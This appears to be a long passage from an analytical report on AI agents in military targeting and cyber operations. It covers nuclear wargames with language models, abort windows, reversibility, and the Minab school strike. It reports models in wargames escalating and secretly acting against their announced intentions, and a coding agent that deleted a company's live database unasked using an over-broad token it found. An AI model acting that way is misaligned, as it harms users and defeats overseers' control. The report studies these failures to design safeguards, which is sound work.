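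Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used newer models, though these have since been replaced too. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

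Payne also built accidents into the game. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model. The opponent saw the action but could not know it was a mistake. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 twice chose a nuclear step short of all-out war, and both times an accident turned it into all-out war. In the formula's terms, an officer on the side that made the error could detect it at once and still be unable to stop its effects, because the other side had already started to respond.

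GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. There were few games of either kind, and the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. The result is still a good reason to test a military agent both with and without a deadline before assuming that it is restrained.

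No people played Payne's 21 games, so we can't tell from the 95% figure whether models are more aggressive than human leaders. The rules or scenarios may have encouraged any player to escalate. Two studies that compared models with people are more useful. Payne reports that Lamparth and colleagues, in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), gave national security experts and language models the same US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Emery, which found that older computer models in wargames also escalated more than human players. Both studies used technology older than today's models, and people in a game know that nobody will die.

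These games cannot show how often a fielded system would escalate. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and says no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Rivera and colleagues warn that their instructions to the models probably influenced the results. An agent in a headquarters would have different instructions, far fewer options and officers above it. But the games do show that a model can treat an opponent's accident as deliberate and respond to it, which is reason enough to test for that behaviour in any agent that reacts to an enemy.

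### Rate limits and automatic halts

Engineers can limit in advance how far an error spreads. If they limit the truck agent to five routes a minute, it sends 75 in 15 minutes instead of 600. If they make it pause after every 50 routes until a person lets it continue, it sends at most 50 before someone has a chance to check them, however long the detection lag.

Knight Capital's loss is strong evidence for automatic halts. The company had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected the limit to the software that placed the orders. After 45 minutes, Knight held positions worth about $6.65 billion. At that average pace, a connected limit would have stopped the trading in about one second.

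An automatic halt works only if the error triggers it. A limit that caught Knight's error would have been easy to set, because no normal morning would produce such holdings. But an agent that sends plausible but wrong routes at its usual speed would stay within every limit on volume. If each agent has its own limit, 20 copies that each pause after 50 routes can still send 1,000. Some actions also do unacceptable harm even once, and a limit of one strike an hour would still allow a mistaken strike on an occupied building.

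Halts can also do harm in war. After the F-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, and they launched nothing more during the invasion. Hawley points out that this largely took Patriot out of the fight, since ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask first, and that luckily no more of them came. A rate limit creates the same problem during a heavy attack, when a commander most needs speed and has the most reason to raise or remove the limit.

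Stock exchanges can halt trading for everyone at once. They added more of these "circuit breakers" after the 2010 crash, and more than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015. Scharre notes that war has no referee who can call a time-out. If one side's agents stop, the other side's may carry on, and an enemy who learns what triggers a halt could cause one on purpose. A commander therefore needs to know what the force will do in the minutes after a halt, including who will take over the agent's work and who will deal with the trucks already on their way to the bridge.

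## Sorting effects by whether they can be undone

Shutting off a faulty agent stops new errors but does not undo earlier ones. An officer who shuts off the truck-routing agent can still radio the drivers and turn them round. If the agent had been sending fire orders to artillery, the shells would already have landed.

Advice is easy to withdraw because it usually has no effect until someone follows it. If an assistant recommends a strike on a warehouse and then finds that it confused two addresses, it can send a correction. The officer loses a few minutes and may still be influenced by the first recommendation, but the warehouse is undamaged.

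Withdrawing an action is harder than withdrawing advice. Someone may be able to call the action off before it takes effect, repair the damage afterwards, or reverse what other people did in response, but often only some of these are possible for a given action. An operator may be able to redirect a missile for most of an hour, but nobody can undo the deaths it causes. A command that disables a computer takes effect at once, but a technician may be able to fix the computer the same afternoon.

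### Calling off an action in time

The abort window is the time between starting an action and the last moment at which someone can still call it off. It helps only if people notice the mistake and respond within it:

detection lag + time to decide + time for the recall to arrive < abort window

Suppose a cruise missile takes 60 minutes to reach a building, and 40 minutes into the flight an analyst realises the building is a clinic. A recall order takes 2 minutes to reach the missile. If the commander takes 10 minutes to decide to recall it, the missile turns away with 8 minutes to spare. If the commander takes 20 minutes, the order arrives 2 minutes after impact.

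Engineers can extend the time in which operators can call off a strike. If a missile has no radio link, that time ends at launch. NAVAIR's *Tomahawk*, a fact sheet from the US Navy's aviation and weapons command, describes a cruise missile that operators can redirect by satellite to any of 15 preset targets or to new coordinates. The missile can also circle over an area while they decide. Operators could in effect call off the strike by sending it to an empty stretch of sea.

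The law gives armed forces a reason to preserve their ability to cancel an attack after launch. The casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists a duty to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the attack is unlawful. After launch, a force can do this only if it can still reach the weapon and somebody is still checking for reasons to stop. An agent that launches an action and moves on to its next task may leave nobody checking.

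Decisive information can arrive very late, as it did when the United States planned to strike Iran in June 2019 after Iran shot down an American drone. President Trump said he cancelled the missile strikes 10 minutes before they were due, after hearing that about 150 people could die, Baldor and Riechmann (2019) reported. In another account, quoted by Fortune (2019), he said the deaths would have come "probably within a half an hour after I said go ahead", which suggests that he had not yet given final approval. So he either used an abort window or refused at an approval step. In both accounts, the strike stopped because he asked how many people would die, which his staff could presumably have told him much earlier.

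### What repair can restore

Cyber damage is often easier to repair than physical damage because a copy of lost data is as good as the original. An army can rebuild a radar station in months but cannot bring back the people killed there. The American research organisation RAND (2009) concluded that permanent effects are hard to produce by cyberattack. That is a reasonable rule for victims with working backups the attack cannot reach.

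In June 2017, malware now known as NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian firm's tax software to companies around the world, including the shipping company Maersk. The White House blamed the Russian military, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The malware encrypted files and demanded payment, as criminals' ransomware does, but paying could not bring the files back. Maersk found backups for most of its servers, but not for the roughly 150 that controlled who could use which system, according to *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021). Those servers backed each other up, and the malware had wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected from the network. Employees carried its data to Britain on a hard drive.

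Maersk then rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in 10 days, though full recovery took nearly two months. A headquarters whose servers continuously copy each other has the same weakness, because the copying that protects it when one machine breaks can also spread a deletion or an infection.

Even a complete repair doesn't give back the time people lost or help those who needed the system while it was down. NotPetya cut off a Pennsylvania hospital group from its computer systems for surgery, heart care and other departments for about a week, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020).

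### Malware that spreads beyond its target

An attacker who releases self-spreading malware may lose control of how many machines will need repair. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, sabotaged industrial control equipment in Iran. By late September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 60% of them in Iran and the rest in more than 150 other countries.

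Stuxnet's creators tried to limit its spread. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after three infections, and the worm otherwise travelled only over local networks. It spread more widely anyway, partly because the organisations it first infected worked with others. Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to five organisations. The limit on damage worked much better. The worm altered industrial controllers only where it found a particular configuration, so most infected computers suffered little harm.

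NotPetya had no comparable limit on damage. It reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, according to a case summary from the New Jersey Courts, and it hit two of Russia's own state energy companies. The drug company Merck said the malware infected about 10,000 of its machines within 90 seconds, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Court Rules in Favor of Merck in $1.4 Billion Insurance Claim*. Maersk's staff needed about two hours to disconnect their global network, and NotPetya spread too fast for anyone to have aborted it in time.

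A White House assessment put the total damage at $10 billion. The figure can only be rough, since estimates differ widely even for a single company. Steinberg and colleagues give Merck's loss as $870 million, but Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers.

### Designing cyberattacks that the attacker can undo

Neil Rowe, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues in *War Crimes from Cyber-Weapons* that cyberattacks spread so easily that they can be almost as uncontrollable as biological weapons. One of his remedies is to design attacks whose damage the attacker can reverse.

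*Towards Reversible Cyberattacks* (Rowe, 2010) describes four methods of making a cyberattack reversible. An attacker can encrypt the victim's data and hand over the key when the fighting ends. The attacker can also scramble programs according to a recorded plan, intercept messages and save them for later delivery, or show false error messages so that the victim believes a working system has failed.

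To restore a program they have scrambled, attackers must apply the exact opposite of each step, starting with the last. Suppose an attacker swaps two blocks of the program, adds 13 to every byte and then attaches two extra bytes at the end. To restore it, the attacker deletes the two extra bytes, subtracts 13 from the others and swaps the blocks back. An AI agent could record its steps more reliably than a tired operator. But if it improvises a step that destroys information, such as overwriting a file, the record won't bring that information back.

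Rowe acknowledges several limits. Returning control of a hospital computer doesn't help a patient who died when the computer delayed a respirator. Victims may lose trust in their computers for a long time, especially after false error messages. They may also load the wrong backup, or disconnect their machines so the attacker cannot reach them to make repairs. In a similar case in August 2010, Iran probably blocked infected computers from contacting Stuxnet's control servers, according to Symantec.

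Stopping an attack can also take too long. During Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia, attackers blocked government and news websites. The sites were fairly easy to repair, but the government could not use them to tell citizens what to do during the invasion. Rowe thinks the attacks would probably have continued for quite a while even if Georgia had surrendered, because the attackers had coordinated them in advance.

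The victim may also not know that the attack is reversible. NotPetya's victims likewise saw encrypted files and a promise to restore them, but the promise was false. A government that finds its supply records encrypted may therefore retaliate as if it had lost them for good. Rowe suggests that attackers sign their attacks and leave the key with a neutral party such as the United Nations. This could work between governments that want a negotiated end to a conflict, but not for an attacker who wants to deny involvement.

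Rowe also asks whether reversible attacks would encourage more attacks, and answers that attackers would still risk sanctions, outrage and counterattack. Those risks may not be enough to keep total harm from rising. If each reversible attack does a tenth as much harm as an irreversible one but leaders approve twenty times as many, the total harm doubles.

### A deleted database and its recovery

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that the deletion took nine seconds. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, which hosted the database, describes what happened. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything.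 It treated deletion as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem, found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send Railway the command. The token gave access to everything in the account, far more than the work required.

Even the people involved had trouble telling whether the deletion was reversible. Customers who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the command the agent used took effect immediately and made the backups look unavailable. PocketOS first heard that Railway could not recover the data and then got it back, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had lost a database through the same command, and a Railway employee told that customer in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was permanent. Railway keeps off-site copies in case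 of disasters, which may explain the recovery, but a customer could not have counted on recovery.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Restoring the data did not undo that disruption for PocketOS's customers.

Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the command as well. Abdelwahab's principle is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". The delay is a good remedy because it doesn't rely on the next agent behaving better. A headquarters could apply the same delay whenever an agent deletes a report or a target file. But it would also need a way to destroy its records immediately if the enemy were about to capture them, and it should not give the agent access to that command.

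### Responses from other people

Calling off an action is harder once other people expect a response. On 24 June 2025, during a new ceasefire, Israel prepared to retaliate for a rocket that Trump said Iran had fired "perhaps by mistake". Trump asked Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, not to attack. A senior Israeli official said Netanyahu replied that he could not cancel the strike completely because Israel had to respond somehow (Axios, *Trump successfully pressures Israel to scale back retaliation strike in Iran*, 2025). Israel cancelled strikes on many targets and hit one radar. Netanyahu's office said Israel refrained from further attacks after the call (Michigan Public, 2025).

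So leaders still had time to cut most of the strike, but politics kept them from cancelling all of it. The call also shows that leaders can sometimes limit a response to what may have been an accident. If two systems responded to each other's moves every 10 seconds, there would be no time for such a call.

Responses to a cyberattack can last much longer than the attack itself, because an attack can reveal how the attacker got in, and the attacker cannot undo that. Stuxnet relied on four flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Within three months of the first public report in June 2010, Microsoft had repaired two of them and knew about the others. The company that issued the digital certificates Stuxnet used to look legitimate had also revoked them.

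Once a method is public, other attackers can use it too. The US National Security Agency kept EternalBlue, one of its methods for breaking into Windows computers, secret for five years until hackers leaked it in April 2017. NotPetya used it two months later. Microsoft had already released a fix for newer versions of Windows, but many owners had not installed it.

Some responses reach well beyond the two sides. Researchers writing in War on the Rocks studied the effects of Stuxnet and of Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance. After such shocks, they write, people may go online less, firms may accept lower profits to reduce their exposure, and states may build national networks at the expense of the global one. An attacker could restore every damaged file without changing any of these decisions.

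### Six military actions compared

The table applies the three questions to six actions. The times are rough estimates, except for Maersk's recovery.

| Action | Abort window | Repair time | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a drone from a bridge to a farm | Seconds, until the camera loses the bridge | Minutes, to fly back | The missed chance to see who crossed |
| Disconnecting one's own server from a network | Almost none | Minutes to hours | Delays to urgent messages |
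| Encrypting an enemy's supply records and keeping the key | Until the program runs | Hours with the key, if the attacker can still reach the machines | Missed deliveries, the exposed method and any retaliation |
| Releasing malware that spreads by itself | Seconds | Nearly two months for Maersk | Loss of data without a separate copy, and what others learn from the code |
| Firing a redirectable cruise missile at a weapons depot | Up to an hour or so | Months for the building | Deaths and any retaliation |
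| Firing an interceptor at an apparent incoming missile | Seconds | None for people on board, if it was a friendly aircraft | Their deaths |

A short abort window can be acceptable if the effect can be undone. Disconnecting a server leaves almost no time to abort, but technicians can usually reconnect it before anyone suffers serious harm. The cruise missile has the longest window and some of the least reversible effects, so the window helps only if people keep checking the target during it. Self-spreading malware has a very short window and may do permanent damage, which is a strong reason to settle every doubt before releasing it.

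The same action can also belong in a different row when circumstances change. Disconnecting a server that guides aircraft through fog could kill people within minutes. A headquarters that permits an agent to disconnect servers should therefore list which ones.

### When waiting is worth the delay

Waiting is valuable when an action is hard to undo and information that could change the decision is on its way. Suppose a drone shows a vehicle that is 90% likely to be a missile launcher and otherwise a civilian lorry. Destroying the launcher is worth 10 units, and hitting the lorry does 50 units of harm. Striking now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4 units on average.

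If a second drone will settle the question in ten minutes and the vehicle stays put, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9 units, because the commander strikes only a launcher. The launcher may drive away first, however, and may then attack someone. Waiting is better if:

(1 − p) × H > p × q × (V + L)

Here p is the chance that the target is real, H is the harm from a mistake, q is the chance of losing a real target while waiting, V is the value of stopping it, and L is the further harm the target does if it escapes. If an escaped launcher does no further harm, waiting is better when the chance of losing it is below about 56%. If it would do 20 units of further harm, the limit falls to about 19%.

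The result is very different when people can easily undo a mistake. Suppose the target is a computer that may be spreading an intruder's software, and wrongly disconnecting it does 1 unit of harm instead of 50. With the other figures unchanged from the first case, waiting is better only if the chance of losing the opportunity is below about 1%. An agent may well be right to disconnect the computer at once.

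No commander can assign an exact value to lives, and the law may forbid a strike even if this calculation supports it. The formula also assumes that the new information will settle the matter. If it won't, waiting is less useful.

A force can sometimes start an action while keeping the decision open. It could launch a Tomahawk and have it circle while a second drone checks the target. But the enemy may see only an approaching missile and respond before the commander has decided whether to strike.

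With an incoming missile, delay is the irreversible choice. If a ship's crew waits to be certain, the missile may hit, so q is close to 1. If the loss of the ship counts as 500 units and the other figures stay the same, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 510, or 459, and the left-hand side is 5, so the crew should fire at once. It should fire even if the object is only 10% likely to be a missile, because the right-hand side is then 51 and the left-hand side is 45.

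But at 1%, the right-hand side falls to about 5 and the left rises to almost 50, so the crew should wait. Waiting would probably also have saved the British Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down in 2003. An air defence crew therefore needs a sound estimate of how likely the object is to be a missile, even if it has only seconds to decide.

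## Comparing advice and action in targeting

An air defence crew may have only seconds to identify an object in the sky. Staff planning a strike on a building may have had years to find out what it is, but they can still be wrong. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab that a US database still listed as part of a naval base. People approved that strike, so it is a useful case for examining what human approval contributes to targeting and what might change without it.

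### The kill chain, stage by stage

AI that advises and AI that acts can both work at every stage of the kill chain. In the hypothetical example below, the possible target is a building beside a naval base.

| Stage | A system that recommends | A system that acts | The check that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Points out new vehicles outside the building | Sends a drone to watch it | Someone asks what the drone will stop watching |
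| Identifying | Suggests that the building is a barracks | Enters it in the target database as a barracks | An analyst consults a second source before others rely on the entry |
| Deciding | Ranks the building among other targets and proposes a missile | Puts it on the strike list and sends the order to a ship | A commander or military lawyer refuses |
| Striking | Shows an operator the latest picture during the missile's flight | Guides the missile to the building with nobody watching | The operator sees children outside and calls off the strike |
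| Assessing | Estimates the damage and suggests whether to strike again | Orders a second strike if the building is still standing | Someone looks at what the first strike hit |

A headquarters would probably notice if it lost the check at the decision stage, because commanders would stop approving strikes. The check at the identification stage is easier to lose without anyone noticing. Changing a database entry from "unknown" to "barracks" has no immediate physical effect, but planners, lawyers and commanders may all rely on that entry years later.

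Removing human review after a strike can also do lasting damage. A person who sees school desks in the rubble can stop a second strike and correct the database, but software that measures only whether the building collapsed would record the strike as a success.

Maven, the American targeting system, gave advice at several of these stages in Iran. As Klare reports, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed munitions and directions of attack.

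### SIPRI's comparison of weapons and advisers

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compared the two technologies for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. They found that the two share many risks of unintended harm. Either kind of system can fail because its data are wrong or out of date, an enemy has tampered with them, or the system is used in surroundings it was not designed for. People may also struggle to understand why the software produced a result, and may discover a fault only after it has done serious harm.

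The main difference is that an autonomous weapon's mistake causes harm directly, while a decision support system's mistake causes harm only if a person acts on it. The two therefore need different safeguards. For weapons, Blanchard and Bruun list limits on the type of target, the area and the length of the mission, and ways to switch the weapon off. For decision support systems, they look at whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the advice.

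Autonomous weapons operate only while a force is carrying out an attack, whereas decision support can shape everything from the first target list to the damage assessment. Its influence on human judgment is therefore wider and in some ways more complex, so the indirect risk it poses is not small.

The user of an autonomous weapon judges whether an attack is lawful before activating the weapon, and that judgment may be out of date by the time of the strike. The user of a decision support system can judge whether each attack is lawful as it comes, but may rely too heavily on the software.

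Blanchard and Bruun acknowledge that systems that advise and systems that act can overlap, as in a Patriot battery, which has manual and automatic modes. An advisory system can also become an autonomous weapon in practice if its users passively approve whatever it proposes, as officers reportedly did with Lavender. The risk therefore depends partly on where a force uses the system, what it is connected to and who must authorise an attack.

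Their comparison is less helpful for AI agents that act early in the kill chain. An agent that adds a building to the target database applies no force, so it isn't an autonomous weapon, but by the action test it does more than advise. A military could therefore overlook both the safeguards for autonomous weapons, because the agent controls no weapon to restrict, and those for advisory AI, because no user has the job of questioning each entry.

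Such an agent could also go without legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Autonomous weapons clearly need this review, but Blanchard and Bruun find it less clear whether decision support systems do. The Red Cross argues that the duty covers systems that influence how a force uses its weapons. On that view, an agent that edits target lists would need a review.

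### What happened at Minab

On 28 February 2026, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school during morning lessons and killed at least 150 people, most of them children. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, between 170 and 264 pupils were there. Satellite images show that the building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound and that a fence later separated it from the base. According to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. Google Earth images show a play area as early as 2017.

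Public evidence also strongly suggests that the missiles were American. Experts who examined pictures of the fragments found that the fragments were consistent with the Tomahawk, which only the United States was known to be using in this war. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports that President Trump first blamed Iran and later said he would accept the results of the Pentagon's investigation.

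Accounts of the attack differ. Just Security describes three missiles, the second of which hit a prayer room where the principal had gathered pupils after the first. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, describes two missiles and says a few children in the prayer room survived. It is not publicly known whether anyone checked the result of the first strike before the next missile arrived. If all the missiles followed a preset plan, nobody had a real chance to learn from the first hit.

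#### How a school stayed on the target list

Most of what is known about the cause comes from press reports, many citing unnamed officials. According to Human Rights Watch's March 2026 statement *Iran*, The New York Times reported that officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). WRTV carried a similar account from two people familiar with the preliminary findings.

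The correct information existed inside the US government. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, which found that an analyst had flagged the changes at the site in 2019. The analyst's digital tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

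The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence and the play area were already there. Old imagery alone would not explain the mistake, because anyone who examined it closely should have seen signs of a school.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The software for developing targets displayed such alerts. The analyst's note described changes at this particular site, whereas the warnings, as reported, concerned the age of the data, so someone could have dismissed one without knowing that the building was a school.

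Warnings about old data may also have been too common to stand out. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former DIA analyst who said in a documentary that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but that they worked far more slowly. According to the analyst, they had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran.

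#### What part AI played

No public evidence shows that an AI system chose the school in Iran as a target. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Reviewers would normally have checked the targets 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they would have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

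Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Pentagon investigators found that reliance on AI contributed, along with outdated intelligence and imagery. Erfan's newsletter, which is openly hostile to the Trump administration, gives more detail from a Bloomberg investigation. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. The Pentagon had also cut the command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the site. Erfan's headline overstates the case against AI, since the article presents AI as one of three failures.

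Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The addition suggests that Maven could not yet do this in February, even if staff were counting on it to. It is not an admission of fault, because a company can add a safeguard it had no duty to provide.

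These accounts are compatible, because software can contribute to an error without making it. If people think a program is checking the data, they may check less themselves. Similar errors also happened before such programs existed. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map.

#### What the Pentagon has released

The Pentagon had not published its findings by mid-October 2026. It assigned the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version in April, according to lawmakers cited by the American broadcaster KEYT. The lawmakers say Central Command has kept it since. In early July, an official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

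On 13 July, members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings on the school strike, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Four days later, *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (PressTV, 2026) reported that a separate intelligence review was also unfinished. By October, the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026).

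Without an official account, even the number of dead remains uncertain.

| Source | Total killed | Children killed |
|---|---|---|
| Erfan, drawing on Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Woodcock and Dorsey | At least 157 | 120, with at least 26 staff |
| Just Security | At least 165 | No separate figure |
| WRTV | 165 | No separate figure |
| PressTV, Iranian state media | 168 civilians | No separate figure |
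| Human Rights Watch, quoting Iranian authorities | At least 175 | No separate figure |
| The New Arab, citing Iranian state media | 182 | 168, with 14 teachers |
| Outlook India | No total | 123 |
| The Decoder | No total | About 120 |

The New Arab and PressTV both use the number 168, but for different groups, possibly because someone mistook a total for a count of children. The other counts of children range from 120 to 123.

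### Whether an agent would have hit the school

None of these reports suggests that software launched the strike by itself, so the people who approved it missed the error. More approvers might not have helped if they had all relied on the same wrong entry. Just Security makes this point about military lawyers, who check at each level of command that targets are lawful. A lawyer who reads only that a building is part of a naval base has no reason to object.

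An AI agent that acted on its own could have made things worse. If it had taken entries from the target database, matched them to missiles and sent the orders to ships, the school would still have been on its list, and no person would have had a last chance to look the building up. The school had been visible in commercial satellite images and had been online for years, so one officer with a current map might have saved it.

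A different agent might have done better than the staff by looking for contrary evidence on every target. It could have compared satellite images from different years, searched public maps and queried other intelligence databases. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for automatic checks of this kind. The agent could have found the analyst's note only if it had access to the tool that held it. If the missing link that hid the note from commanders had also hidden it from the agent, the agent would have had to rely on the public evidence.

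However, an agent can search records without having authority to strike. Reading them and telling an officer that a target looks like a school is advice. A force could therefore benefit from the search and keep the approval step. It could also let the agent put a doubtful target on hold while a person still releases every strike. A hold is an action, but it usually has little downside when the target is a fixed building.

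A hold would have to be selective as well as harder to dismiss than the warnings that officials reportedly ignored. In an invented example, a staff has 1,000 targets, of which 800 have overdue records and 5 have become civilian buildings. If the agent holds every target with an overdue record and each check takes 30 minutes, the staff needs 400 hours. If it holds only sites whose appearance has changed, it might stop 40 targets, including 4 of the 5 civilian buildings, and the checks would take 20 hours. It would miss one civilian building, but a commander on the eve of a war is far more likely to allow 20 hours of checking than 400. A real force would have to measure its own numbers.

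Evidence from the Pentagon's files could show which kind of agent the case argues for or against:

- **What the approvers saw.** If the software displayed a warning about Minab and someone dismissed it, a firm hold might have saved the school. If it displayed none, an agent that used only the same data would probably have made the same mistake.
- **What reviewers rejected that week.** If they removed thirty other outdated targets, acting without them could have led to more strikes like this one. If they removed none despite many errors on the list, their approval protected very little.
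- **Whether the note was within reach.** Investigators could establish whether Maven had access to the 2019 tool, and whether a search for the site would have brought up the note.

Evaluators could also run a replay, giving an agent and several human teams the same old target records and a wartime deadline. Some of the records would be for buildings that have since become schools or clinics. The evaluators would count the civilian buildings that the agent and each team failed to identify, and the valid targets they delayed needlessly. The agent would need a version of the replay without the reporting on Minab, because it might otherwise recognise the case.

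The public evidence about Minab is a good reason to connect the databases and automate the search for contrary evidence. It is a much weaker reason to let software launch a strike, since nothing reported so far suggests that requiring a person's final approval kept anyone from discovering the truth about the target.

### The duty to take feasible precautions

The law of war already requires the kind of search that could have saved the school. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and must take constant care to spare civilians. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security describes these duties as binding customary law.

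How much checking is feasible depends on the time, resources and circumstances. A crew may have only a minute to check a radar that is about to move, but a force can check a fixed building many times before a war begins. Just Security therefore finds it hard to see how a strike on a school visible in unclassified images could meet the standard, and concludes that the failure to verify the intelligence was itself a violation. Human Rights Watch also calls the reported findings evidence of a violation. Neither judgment requires an intent to hit a school. Intent matters for a war crimes charge, which Just Security considers unlikely to succeed on the known facts, but prosecution for dereliction of duty under US military law would not require intent.

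A decision support system can help people meet the duty by showing them evidence they would otherwise miss, including nearby homes and hospitals that an explosion might damage. It can also make the duty harder to meet. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI removes "friction" from targeting, meaning the pauses in which people doubt, verify and consider the law. They don't measure how much the staff checked before and after Maven was introduced, so the size of the effect is unknown, but the reports of warnings ignored for expediency fit their argument.

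An acting system can keep checking a target after people have moved on to the next one. If a new picture shows children outside, the system could divert the missile, which would serve the duty to cancel an attack on a civilian target. This works only if engineers have built the system to look for reasons to stop. A missile that just compares the building below with a stored picture would have found a match at the school, which had been mistaken for a barracks.

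Better software may also change what the law requires. If a program can compare a thousand targets with public maps in an hour, a commander can hardly claim that there was no time to do so. Woodcock and Dorsey fear instead that armed forces will get used to a faster pace and come to regard less checking as reasonable. Both could happen at once, if a force can check more than ever but believes it has no time to do so.

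Blanchard and Bruun note that states agree legal responsibility stays with people, so a commander cannot pass it to an agent. A commander who let an agent release strikes would have to decide beforehand which sources it must consult, how old they may be and when it must stop. If the imagery for the Minab strike really was seven years old, a firm five-year limit would have delayed the strike until someone had looked at a newer image.

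## Comparing advice and action in cyber operations

A headquarters that lets software choose a target for an air strike still needs a ship, a missile and a crew to carry out the strike. In cyber operations, which include defending one's own computer networks and attacking an opponent's, an AI agent can act on its decisions without them, because its orders are computer commands sent over a network it already uses.

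### Why advice turns into action so easily

Many of the tools that defenders use to investigate an intrusion can also act on it. Software that lets an analyst inspect a laptop remotely can often also cut it off from the network or delete its files, whereas a program that reads satellite pictures cannot damage a building. An agent that uses such remote-access software to look things up may need only one more permission to act, and an administrator can grant it in a minute.

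Mistakes also take effect sooner, because there is almost no time to abort a command to disable a computer. An agent can send its next command before a person has finished reading the last one, so requiring approval for every command makes it much slower.

Even collecting information for an adviser involves acting when the information is inside an opponent's network. A satellite can photograph an enemy depot without touching it, but an agent must break into a private network before it can look around. That access is much of what it would need to do damage. An opponent who discovers the agent can't easily tell whether it is there to read files or destroy them, and may respond as though it will destroy them.

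### Flagging, isolating and attacking

Suppose a laptop in a brigade's logistics office starts connecting to servers it has never used at two in the morning. An agent could alert an analyst, disconnect the laptop from the network, or trace the connection to a computer abroad and disable that computer.

| | Flags the laptop | Isolates the laptop | Attacks the computer abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes at once | Nothing outside the analyst's screen | The laptop loses its connection | Somebody else's computer stops working |
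| What the agent must get right | Whether the behaviour is unusual | Whether an intrusion is likely enough to justify losing the laptop | Who owns the computer, what depends on it, and whether the intruder is really using it |
| Who suffers from a mistake | The analyst, who loses some time | The logistics officer, who can't send the morning's fuel orders | The owner, who may be a bystander |
| Who would report the mistake | The analyst | The logistics officer, by telephone | Perhaps nobody, or a foreign government |

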